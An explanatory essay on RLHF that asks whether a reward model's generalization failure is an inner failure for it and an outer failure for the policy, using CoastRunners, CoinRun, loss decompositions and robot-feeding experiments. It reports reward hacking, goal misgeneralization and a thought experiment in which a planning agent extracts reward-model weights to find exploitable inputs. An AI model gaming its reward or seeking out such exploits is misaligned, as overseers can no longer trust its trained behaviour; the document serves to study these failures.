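# When a Reward Model Generalizes Badly: One Model's Inner Failure as Another's Outer Failure

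## Reward models, policies, and the two kinds of alignment failure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system toward aims that nobody can write as a formula. People compare pairs of the system's answers and mark the better answer in each pair. Developers fit one neural network, the reward model, to these judgements, then train a second network, the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An error in the reward model therefore becomes part of the policy's training target.

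AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their designers intend, commonly divide failures into outer failures, in which the designers trained the system on the wrong objective, and inner failures, in which the objective was right but the trained system came to pursue something else. Telling the two apart is fairly easy when a person wrote the objective by hand. In RLHF, however, the objective is itself a trained model, the reward model, which can generalize wrongly from correct examples. An inner failure of the reward model may therefore also be an outer failure for the policy. Whether that description is accurate depends on how developers train the two models and on the exact definitions of "outer" and "inner".

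*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of post-training, the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. Post-training now also includes reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers. RLHF still dominates post-training for style and subtle human preferences, where developers have no correct answer to check against and must rely on a learned score.

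### From comparisons to a policy

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three connected processes: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimizing the policy. Developers usually start with a language model they have already fine-tuned on demonstrations of good answers. They sample several answers to each prompt from this model and ask labelers which they prefer. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model's data covered about 33,000 prompts, and the labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

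A single comparison carries very little information. The running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) is a pair of answers to the question of who the president of South Africa is. One answer reads "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The person comparing them preferred the second. The label records that preference but not the reason for it, so it fits a rule that favours correct answers and a rule that favours long or cautious ones equally well.

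Let u be the intended value of an answer, meaning how good it is by the designers' real aims, and let h be the score that the feedback process (the people, their instructions and their tools) would give it. The comparison labels carry information about h. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, warns that success with the labelers who supplied the training data shows a good fit to their judgements but does not show whether those judgements capture what the designers care about. A gap between h and u is a fault in the feedback. But a reward model can also go wrong where h and u agree perfectly, and this second possibility blurs the line between inner and outer failure.

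The reward model, r̂, takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number. Developers typically build it from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single score. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ at

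P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r̂(x, y₁) / [exp r̂(x, y₁) + exp r̂(x, y₂)]

Dividing top and bottom by exp r̂(x, y₁) turns this into

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88 percent. In this model, the size of a lead reflects how consistently people choose one answer over the other, and that consistency serves as the measure of how much better the answer is.

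Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one comparison in which the labeler preferred y₁, the loss is

L = −log σ(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂))

The loss is about 0.13 when r̂ scores the preferred answer 2 points above the other, and about 2.13 when r̂ scores it 2 points below. Training minimizes the average loss over the comparison data.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding any amount f(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x therefore leaves the loss unchanged, so scores of 3 and 1 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 103 and 101. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions that differ in this way as equivalent, and proves that they give the same preference probabilities and the same best policy under the objective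 described next. Comparisons fix scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so a single score means nothing on its own, and neither does a difference between scores for answers to different prompts. Developers choose the zero point by convention. The InstructGPT team, for example, shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

This freedom is harmless. It is more serious that the loss has no term for an answer that nobody compared. The network still scores such an answer, based on whatever regularities it learned from its training pairs.

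In the last stage developers train the policy π, which gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). With π₀ for the starting model, the objective is to maximize

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

Both averages are over the prompts and the answers the policy produces. The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty, which discourages the policy from moving its answer probabilities away from the starting model's, and β sets its weight. Suppose training raises the probability of some answer from 1 percent to 50 percent. The natural logarithm of that 50-fold increase is about 3.9, so with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.39 points from the reward each time the policy gives that answer. The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, in which an answer's probability grows exponentially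 with its score.

Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is meant to preserve variety in the answers and to keep the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. The second purpose implies that developers expect the scores to become unreliable elsewhere. No person judges the answers at this stage. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 31,000 prompts used to train the policy had no human labels, and the reward model supplied the reward. Developers can have labelers compare answers from the newer policy and then retrain the reward model, but most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from the earlier, supervised models.

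### Outer and inner alignment

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, count this division of labour as an advantage. The reward model learns what to achieve, the policy learns how to achieve it, and developers can consider separately whether each matches the user's intentions. But a correct reward model does not guarantee a correct policy. The reward-result gap is their term for the difference between the reward model and the reward function that the policy appears to be maximizing. In principle, that reward function can be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour a reward that would explain it. Most of the causes of the gap they list are mundane, such as too little exploration, sparse rewards and badly chosen training settings.

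Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, isolated one cause and built the present vocabulary around it. Their subject is a trained network that is itself an optimizer, by which they mean that it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below") and its internal criterion the mesa-objective. The procedure that trains the network, usually some form of gradient descent, is the base optimizer, and the criterion it applies is the base objective. Programmers choose the base objective. Nobody chooses the mesa-objective, which is simply whatever criterion produced good performance during training. Their two definitions follow:

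- The outer alignment problem is that of eliminating the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intended goal.
- The inner alignment problem is that of eliminating the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

The names "inner" and "outer" refer to where Hubinger and colleagues locate each problem. They place the inner problem entirely within the machine learning system, and the outer problem between the system and the people outside it. They say a misaligned mesa-optimizer produces one kind of reward-result gap, since a network that optimizes for the wrong thing will tend to behave accordingly.

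Leike and colleagues define the reward-result gap relative to the reward model, whether or not that model is correct. If the reward model overrates a bad answer and the policy follows it by producing that answer, there is no reward-result gap. Hubinger and colleagues also paraphrase the gap more loosely, as a difference between what a trained system does and what its programmers want, which would include the reward model's mistakes. Only the stricter definition corresponds to inner alignment.

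Their inner alignment problem applies only to learned optimizers. A network that runs on a large stock of reflex-like rules has no mesa-objective, so it cannot have the wrong one, however badly it behaves. The definition is hard to apply because whether a network is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, which cannot be determined from behaviour alone. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) dropped the requirement that the model be an optimizer. They say a model misgeneralizes its goal if it received correct feedback in training but, in a new situation, behaves consistently with an unintended goal while retaining the capabilities needed for the intended one. The model need not represent a goal internally or have any desire to pursue it. They do not count models that merely get stuck or act at random, although these have also failed to generalize.

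The broader notion has since appeared in policy documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes "goal misspecification", where developers or users give a model a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the one they intend, from "goal misgeneralisation", where the model draws incorrect general lessons from its training data. In this wider sense, inner misalignment is any gap between the objective used in training and what the trained model competently pursues, whether or not the model performs an internal search.

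### A boat race and a coin

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example of an outer failure. In the video game CoastRunners, players understand the aim as finishing a boat race quickly and ahead of the others. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect success in the race. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes the result to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. Here the intermediate rewards changed the optimal policy from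 finishing the race to circling the lagoon, so more thorough training would not have helped.

CoinRun is the corresponding example for inner failure. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it as a platform game in which a character starts at the far left, avoids obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained agents on levels like this, with a reward of 10 for the coin, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

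During training, "reach the coin" and "go right" had required the same actions, so the reward did not favour the first over the second. Hubinger and colleagues had described the same problem in a thought experiment, in which an agent that has only seen red doors might learn to seek either doors or red things. Langosco and colleagues also considered whether their agent was heading for the wall beside which the coin had always stood, but further experiments favoured "go right". When just 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin far more often.

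CoinRun clearly meets the broader definition, but it is uncertain whether it meets the 2019 one. Langosco and colleagues infer the agent's goal from its behaviour, which does not show that the network searches over plans using an internal criterion.

The two games differ in how much reward the bad behaviour earned. Circling the lagoon earned more than finishing the race, so the reward was at fault. Running past the coin earned nothing, so the reward was sound and the agent had learned the wrong thing from it. This check is possible because in both games a person wrote the reward as an explicit rule. The rule "ten points for the coin" scores behaviour correctly wherever the coin is, including in levels that no agent saw during training.

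RLHF gives up that advantage. OpenAI suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles, and such feedback does save designers from having to write a rule. But in the same post, OpenAI cautioned that a reward function learned from some environments could extrapolate badly to others. According to Leike and colleagues, the reward model has to be accurate even on states the agent has never visited, whereas machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from their training distribution.

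Suppose the labelers judged every pair correctly, but the reward model still gives a high score to a kind of bad answer that was absent from the comparison data, and the policy learns to produce it. The bad answer earned a high reward, as circling the lagoon did. But it did so because the reward model had learned the wrong rule from correct examples, as the agent in CoinRun had. Is this an outer failure, an inner failure, or both?

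## How one model's generalization failure becomes another's flawed objective

The case for answering "both" is a short argument with three premises:

1. The labels in the comparison data were correct, but the reward model that learned from them scores some new answers wrongly.
2. Developers train the policy on those scores, and that stage of training contains no other information about what people want.
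3. A gap between the objective used in training and what the designers want is outer misalignment.

The reward model learned the wrong rule from correct examples (premise 1), which is an inner failure in the broad sense. The policy's training objective is therefore wrong (premises 2 and 3), which is an outer failure. Both conclusions can be true because "inner" and "outer" describe how a network relates to the objective that trained it, and RLHF trains two networks on two objectives.

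Premise 2 is too strong as it stands, because the starting model π₀ does carry information about what people want. It learned from human text and usually from demonstrations of good answers. The best policy π* under the penalized objective satisfies, for any two answers to the same prompt,

log[π\*(y₁ | x) / π\*(y₂ | x)] = log[π₀(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] + [r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)] / β

π₀ sets the starting odds between two answers, and any change comes from the difference in their reward model scores. Neither the feedback process's score h nor the intended value u appears in the equation. Suppose π₀ makes a good answer four times as likely as a bad one, the reward model scores the bad one 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The odds in favour of the good answer fall by a factor of about 7.4, so the reward model's error makes the bad answer nearly twice as likely as the good one. Premise 2 therefore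 holds for what this stage of training changes, though not for everything the policy has learned.

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the policy's own answers and retrain the reward model on them, though the policy still trains on r̂ alone between rounds of labelling. Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off in how often to retrain: doing it too often wastes information in the labels, and doing it too rarely lets the policy move into regions where the reward model is unreliable. New labels correct overrated features more readily than underrated ones. Overrated features become more common in the policy's answers, so labelers can mark them down, but underrated features disappear from the answers, which leaves labelers nothing to compare.

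The argument also has the unstated condition that the policy must produce the overrated answers during training. The reward model is usually not part of the finished product, and it affects the policy only through the scores it gives during training. If r̂ would give a high score to a string of nonsense but the policy never generates that string, the error does no harm. Casper and colleagues give a reason to expect the policy to find such errors. When developers run the stages one after another, the reward model is typically inaccurate off distribution, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go".

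### Feedback error and reward model error

A wrong objective for the policy can come from the people or from the network that learned from them. Adding and subtracting h separates these sources:

u − r̂ = (u − h) + (h − r̂)

The difference u − h is the feedback error, and h − r̂ is the reward model error. Since a single score means nothing on its own, the equation applies only to differences between answers to one prompt. With Δ for the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, it becomes

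Δu − Δr̂ = (Δu − Δh) + (Δh − Δr̂)

This is true by arithmetic for any numbers, but it assumes that u and h share a scale and that there is a single h. The second assumption is doubtful. Casper and colleagues cite three RLHF projects in which labelers agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63 and 77 percent of the time. One workable convention is to define h as the score that reproduces how often the whole pool of labelers, under their original instructions, would choose each answer. If the majority's preferences then override those of a minority the designers also meant to serve, the loss counts as feedback error.

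Consider two answers to the question of which planet in the solar system has the shortest day. Answer A is "Jupiter, just under ten hours", which is correct. Answer B is three confident paragraphs in favor of Saturn, which is wrong. Suppose A's intended value is 2 points higher than B's.

| Situation | Δu | Δh | Δr̂ | Feedback error | Reward model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B fools the labelers, and the reward model predicts their choice | 2 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
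| The labelers would choose A, but the reward model favours B | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| B fools the labelers, but the reward model favours A | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 | −3 |

B earns 1 point more than A if it fools the labelers and the reward model accurately predicts their choice. It earns the same advantage if the labelers would have chosen A but the reward model misjudges the pair. The policy's training and the damage to its objective are identical in both cases. The only difference is whether the reward model correctly predicted a human mistake or made a mistake of its own.

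The table also shows why premise 1 has to specify correct labels. If B fools the labelers and the reward model fails to predict their mistake, the reward model has failed at its own task, but the two errors cancel and the policy receives the right target by luck. So a generalization failure in the reward model does not by itself guarantee a wrong objective for the policy.

Even careful, honest labelers can produce feedback error. Casper and colleagues give an example in which evaluators always rate actions of type A at 1. They rate actions of type B at 10 in 40 percent of cases, but overlook their value in the other 60 percent and rate them at 0. B's average rating is 4, well above A's, yet A wins 60 percent of the comparisons. A reward model that fitted those choices perfectly would score A about 0.4 points above B. The reward model error would be zero, and the wrong ranking would come entirely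 from the judgements and the comparison format, which records which action won but not by how much.

The term "reward hacking" is commonly used for both kinds of error. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it as optimizing an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. These definitions compare only the proxy with the true reward, so they don't depend on how the proxy came to be wrong. A report that a policy "hacked its reward model" therefore doesn't specify whether the original error came from the labelers or the reward model.

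A policy can also fail to pursue the objective it was given. Let r_π stand for the reward that the policy's behaviour appears to maximize. Then

Δu − Δr_π = (Δu − Δh) + (Δh − Δr̂) + (Δr̂ − Δr_π)

The added difference, Δr̂ − Δr_π, is what Leike and colleagues call the reward-result gap. It can be large even when the reward is flawless, as it was for the agent that ran past the coin. Language models trained by RLHF might fail this way too. Casper and colleagues cite a scenario from Shah and colleagues in which such a system comes to pursue the mechanism that administers the reward instead of the goal the reward was meant to convey.

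### Where the system boundary falls

Alignment researchers have discussed a thought experiment in which the reward model is the only source of error. The feedback is perfect, so h equals u for every outcome, but it is impractical to use at every training step. Developers therefore fit a reward model to a sample of the feedback and train an agent on the reward model in parallel. The agent tries to maximize r̂ and has learned no other goal. It can also plan, meaning it can work out a sequence of actions that would earn a high reward without having tried it. The reward model scores outcomes correctly except for some that are off-distribution.

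An agent that plans well enough will look for those outcomes. In an extreme case, it obtains the reward model's weights, uses gradient descent to search for the inputs with the highest scores, and then finds actions that produce them. Interpretability researchers do something similar with image classifiers when they adjust an image to maximize the network's output for "Dalmatian", and the result is not a picture of a dog. Parallel training offers some protection, since human judges will see any exploit the agent tries during training and can correct the score. But it doesn't protect against a plan that the agent works out internally before first trying it, so some researchers consider the scenario potentially catastrophic.

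The reward model error accounts for the whole of this bad outcome. One can still argue that the failure is neither outer nor inner, but that argument uses a different objective for each test. The test for outer failure uses the human signal, which was perfect, so the feedback error is zero. The test for inner failure uses r̂, the reward the agent was trained on and pursues, so the reward-result gap is also zero. Neither test covers the reward model error, which arises between the human signal and r̂.

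The failure appears again when the objective stays fixed throughout. Whether it is called an inner or an outer failure then depends on the system boundary, that is, which components count as the system.

If we treat the reward model as the system, the failure is inner, because its training signal was correct and it generalized wrongly. If we treat the policy as the system, the failure is outer, because its training signal, r̂, was wrong. If we treat the reward model and the policy together as the system, the failure is again inner, because the human feedback was right but the resulting behaviour was wrong.

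The combined boundary fits the original vocabulary surprisingly well, because Hubinger and colleagues drew the line between inner and outer at the edge of the machine learning system. During RLHF, r̂ acts much like a mesa-objective of the combined system, because it is a learned criterion inside the system that directs a search for high-scoring answers.

But no single objective trained the combined system. Gradient descent lowered a comparison loss for the reward model and raised a score for the policy, and no training step applied the perfect human signal to both. That signal was the developers' purpose in building the pipeline, not a quantity that training computed across both networks. After training, developers also usually release the policy without the reward model. A user who receives a bad answer is dealing with a policy that learned exactly what its training rewarded, so "outer failure"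 describes that network's failure more informatively.

The boundary also affects what a developer would try to change. A developer who sees an inner failure of the reward model would examine how the network extends the labelers' judgements to new cases. The label "outer failure" correctly identifies the policy's objective as bad, but it doesn't explain why, and could lead the developer to revise the labelers' instructions instead. That would achieve nothing in this thought experiment, because the labelers' judgements were already perfect.

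### How existing classifications place the error

Casper and colleagues organize their survey by the three stages of RLHF, so they do not have to choose a boundary. The reward model group covers failures that can occur even with high-quality feedback, and the policy group covers those that can occur even when the reward model accurately reflects human evaluations. For both groups, they assume that the previous stage went well, and the decomposition above isolates each difference in the same way.

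Casper and colleagues list misgeneralization twice, once for reward models, which can misgeneralize from correctly labelled data, and once for policies, which can misgeneralize from correct rewards, as the CoinRun agent did. Reward models misgeneralize partly because many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons. Casper and colleagues classify both problems as fundamental, meaning that a complete solution would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They put the effects of training the reward model and policy together in a separate group and consider them tractable, meaning that better methods within RLHF could address them.

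Sorting failures by training stage does not always give the same result as sorting them by gap. Casper and colleagues note that if sounding confident and being correct go together in the starting model's answers, the reward model will learn that confidence is good and reinforce it in the policy. They discuss this as a policy problem, a bias that the starting model brings into policy training. Because the policy only learned from the reward model's score, the mistake counts as reward model error in the decomposition, at least where labelers would have preferred a hesitant correct answer to a confident wrong one.

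*Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models* (Pitis, 2023) also gives reward misgeneralization its own category. Its other categories are model misspecification, in which developers assume the wrong form for the reward model, and ambiguous preferences. Both surveys distinguish bad generalization by the reward model from bad feedback.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, uses the terms inner and outer alignment. For outer alignment, he asks whether we would like a model that was really trying to optimize the training objective. For inner alignment, he asks how the training procedure can guarantee that the resulting model will try to optimize it. Both questions apply directly to a learned reward in one of the eleven proposals, in which developers jointly train a reward model and an agent for a particular task or environment.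 The agent learns to halt when a situation is too unlike its training, and people use transparency tools to inspect the inside of both networks.

Hubinger treats the accuracy of this reward model as a question of outer alignment. The feedback must be sufficient to make the reward model correct, in the limit of training, wherever the agent believes it is on distribution. A wrong score does no harm in a situation the agent recognizes as unfamiliar, because the agent stops there, but it becomes an outer alignment problem if the agent mistakes the situation for a familiar one.

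Hubinger's inner alignment question for the same proposal is whether people with transparency tools can prevent "deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behavior in either the reward model or the agent". As a possible safeguard, he mentions verifying that the reward model performs no optimization at all. On this division, a reward model that merely scores Saturn's three paragraphs too high is an outer problem, while one that has become an optimizer with its own objective is an inner problem. The division is not perfectly clean, because he also counts whether the reward model develops optimization in the limit as a factor in outer alignment.

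Hubinger therefore supports the conclusion about the policy more than the one about the reward model. He uses "inner" only for networks that pursue an objective, and a reward model can make an ordinary scoring mistake without pursuing one. Also, if "in the limit" is taken literally, a wrong score doesn't count as a failure when enough further feedback would eventually remove it, even though it would still misdirect a policy trained on it in the meantime.

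### Tracing a confident wrong answer

Suppose a finished policy, asked about the shortest day, gives the three paragraphs about Saturn. The answer alone does not reveal which gap produced it. Four questions help, and each of them compares B with the short correct answer A:

1. Would careful judges, with time and good sources, prefer A?
2. Would the original labelers have preferred A under their original instructions?
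3. Did the reward model score B above A?
4. Did the policy produce answers like B during training and earn high scores for them?

Careful judges' assessments serve as a proxy for the intended value u, and the original labelers' assessments reveal h. Running the reward model on both answers gives the difference in r̂. The training records show whether that difference ever affected the policy.

| Careful judges prefer A | Original labelers prefer A | Reward model favours B | Policy earned high scores for answers like B | Likely source |
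|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Feedback error |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reward model error |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | The policy's own failure |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |

If the original labelers would have been fooled into choosing B, the reward model predicted their choice correctly, and the policy's objective was wrong even though no network generalized badly. If they would have chosen A, but the policy still earned high scores for answers like B, the case fits the argument because the same failure is inner for the reward model and outer for the policy.

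If the reward model favours A, the policy gave an answer that its objective would have penalized. The policy may simply be undertrained, meaning that it sometimes gave such answers in training and earned low scores for them, but had not yet stopped. Or answers like B may never have come up in training, and the policy may have extended some habit to a new kind of question. The second possibility is policy misgeneralization if the policy is competently pursuing an unintended goal rather than making a random slip.

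The second question is hard to answer because the original labelers never saw this pair. One labeler's answer now would be weak evidence, since two labelers may disagree about a quarter of the time or more. A fair test would show the pair to many labelers from the same pool, under the same instructions and time limits. Giving the labelers new instructions or extra time to check would mean asking a version of the first question instead.

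The first question won't reveal a fault if B fools the careful judges too. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. The usual way of evaluating a reward model has the same weakness. Developers train a policy on it and have people rate the results, so training and evaluation both rely on human approval, and Casper and colleagues warn that their failures will then be correlated. Such a check can catch a reward model that departs from its labelers' judgments, but it will tend to miss mistakes that the labelers and evaluators share.

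The case is unclear when the reward model overrates B but the policy never produced anything like B in training. The reward model's error then cannot have taught the policy this answer. Much depends on what counts as "like B". The policy may have earned high scores for long, assured answers to other questions, and those answers may have been correct. In that case the rewards were deserved, and the policy carried the assured style over to a question it could not answer. The reward model would have made the same mistake if it had scored that answer.

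## What counts as misgeneralization by a reward model

The argument starts from a reward model that learned from correct labels and still scores some new answers wrongly. Wrong scores are easy to find, but showing that they come from bad generalization is harder, because scores can also look wrong when labelers make mistakes, the model of how people choose is poor, the network is too small, or people simply disagree.

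### Measuring the gap

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the mismatch between the average comparison loss on answers from the trained policy and the average on the kind of answers that supplied the comparison data. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a number that is positive when the reward model predicts people's choices less well on the policy's answers. Both sets of labels have to come from the same pool of labelers under the same instructions.

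The raw loss needs one correction, because it rises when labelers are closely divided, even if the reward model is perfect. Suppose 88 percent of labelers agree on the better answer in every compared pair, and the reward model predicts exactly 88 percent. Its average loss is about 0.37. Now suppose the trained policy's answers are all equally good, so labelers split evenly, and the reward model correctly predicts 50 percent. Its loss is now 0.69, a gap of about 0.33, even though both predictions are exactly right.

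Subtracting the loss that a perfect predictor would incur solves this. If p is the share of labelers who choose an answer and q is the share the reward model predicts, the remainder is

excess loss = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The excess loss is zero only when q equals p. For the two answers about the shortest day, labelers would favour the correct answer by 2 points, but the reward model scores the wrong one 1 point higher. The labelers' probability of preferring the correct answer, p, is therefore 0.88, while the reward model's, q, is 0.27, and the excess loss is about 0.83. The generalization gap is the average excess loss on the policy's answers minus the average on new answers like the ones labelers compared.

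A sound estimate of the gap also needs some pairs in which one answer comes from the trained policy and the other from elsewhere, such as the starting model. If the reward model overrates length and every answer from the trained policy is long, the error raises the scores of any two of those answers about equally, so it shows up only when one of them is compared with an answer from another source.

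### Faults that look like misgeneralization

Labeling mistakes do not count toward the gap when the reward model predicts them. The share p measures what labelers choose, right or wrong. If labelers prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident, and the reward model predicts that they will, the excess loss is zero and the fault is feedback error.

Ordinary disagreement among labelers doesn't count either. If 60 percent of labelers prefer an answer and the reward model predicts 60 percent, it has no excess loss, although two in five labelers disagree with its ranking. Zhao warns against treating all such disagreement as noise, since a reward model can be highly accurate on held-out comparisons and still fail systematically for a minority of raters.

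A wrong model of choice is a different problem. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a single score and that every choice reflects those scores. Suppose labelers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70 percent of the time, because a different merit stands out in each pairing. No three scores can reproduce that cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, with an excess loss of about 0.08 per comparison that more data cannot remove. Casper and colleagues cite a related proof that binary preferences alone cannot identify a mixture of several people's reward functions.

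A network with too little capacity also has an error that more data won't remove. An overfitted network, by contrast, memorizes its training pairs, so its error is low on those pairs and high on others. Comparing the excess loss in three places helps to tell these faults apart.

| Fault | Training pairs | New pairs of the same kind | Pairs with the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong choice model or too little capacity | High | High | High |
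| Overfitting | Low | High | High |
| Bad generalization off distribution | Low | Low | High |
| Labelers fooled, reward model predicts them | Low | Low | Low |

Overfitting to correct labels is also a generalization failure, so it satisfies the premise. Subtracting a reward model's error on the original answers from its error on the changed answers isolates the error added by the change. Real reward models can have several of these faults at once, and the subtraction removes only error that is equally large on both sets of answers.

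*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on several datasets, including 160,800 pairs of dialogues from Anthropic about helpfulness and harmlessness. In 26 percent of those pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to the dialogue that people had rejected. This figure is not a generalization gap, because the model had trained on these pairs.

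Much of the 26 percent may not be errors by the reward model, since labelers disagree with one another at a similar rate. Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, judge the pairs, and it rated the two dialogues equal in 73 percent of them. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label 34 percent of the time when the reward model had contradicted that label both before and after training on this dataset, and 86 percent of the time when the reward model had matched it both times.

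### Many scores fit the same comparisons

Correct labels may not determine a reward model's scores, even when the model fits them perfectly. Suppose it scores an answer as a·c + b·l, where c measures correctness and l measures length. In every compared pair, one answer is one unit more correct and one unit longer than the other, so its score is a + b higher. If labelers prefer that answer 88 percent of the time, training settles at a + b = 2, but any a and b with that sum fit equally well. The model could therefore reward only correctness (a = 2, b = 0) or only length (a = 0, b = 2).

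The two versions rank the answers differently in a new pair where the correct answer is one unit shorter. The correct answer's lead is now a − b, which is 2 in one version and −2 in the other.

The final weights depend on the initial ones. In every training comparison, the two answers differed by the same amount on both features, so each step of gradient descent changes a and b equally, and a − b stays constant. A model that starts at a = 0 and b = 1 finishes at a = 0.5 and b = 1.5. It scores the short correct answer 1 point below the long wrong one, as it did before training. More comparisons of the same kind would not change this, but comparisons of short correct answers with long wrong ones would.

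Some ambiguity survives even unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much for an agent that moves between states and earns a reward at each step. Labelers compare its trajectories, or sequences of steps, and choose between them as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If they can compare every possible fragment of a trajectory, unlimited comparisons fix the reward of every step that can occur. If they compare only complete trajectories from a starting state, another freedom remains. One can add

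γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ gives each state a number and γ is the discount on later rewards. Along a trajectory these additions cancel one another, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. If Φ is the same for all starting states, every total shifts by the same amount and no comparison changes.

Perfectly consistent labelers reveal less than noisy ones, because their choices show the order of the options but not the size of the differences. For example, three outcomes worth 0, 1 and 3 have the same order as three worth 0, 2 and 3. But an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes is worth 1.5, so it beats the middle outcome under the first set of values and loses to it under the second.

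Casper and colleagues cite Skalse and colleagues when they argue that reward models can misgeneralize from correct labels. The result supports that argument less strongly than it seems to. Skalse and colleagues show that most of the ambiguity is harmless if developers want only an optimal policy for the same environment. Consistent comparisons under uncertain outcomes are an exception. The harmful ambiguity concerns steps that were impossible or unreachable in the original environment. If a new environment makes very different states reachable, the learned reward there depends mostly on inductive bias, the learner's tendency to settle on some fits rather than others.

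The analysis also assumes unlimited data and people who choose exactly as the model predicts. Comparison data for language models is finite and covers a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the example of correctness and length is closer to the practical problem.

### Features that accompany good answers

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on a feature that merely accompanies what matters. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for it in three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They used each task's known true reward to label the preference comparisons and later to judge the policies.

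The reward model was given all the information needed to determine the true reward. It was trained on 52,326 comparisons and tested on 1,770 comparisons of new trajectories. One policy was then trained on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, and the results were averaged over three runs.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward | Learned reward of the two policies, in that order |
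|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

In all three tasks, the worse policy earned more of the learned reward than the better one. It would have earned less if the learned reward had been sound and only policy training had failed. Comparing different policies in this way also exposes an error shared by all of one policy's behaviour.

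In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a low signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have rewarded a small distance between them. These measures agree when the spoon is in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves behind the head, so the reward keeps rising. The robot therefore moved the spoon behind the head. Position was a relevant feature, but the reward model had learned the wrong function of it, so deleting irrelevant inputs did not help.

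In the reaching task, high joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the trained policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and speeds from the reward model's inputs.

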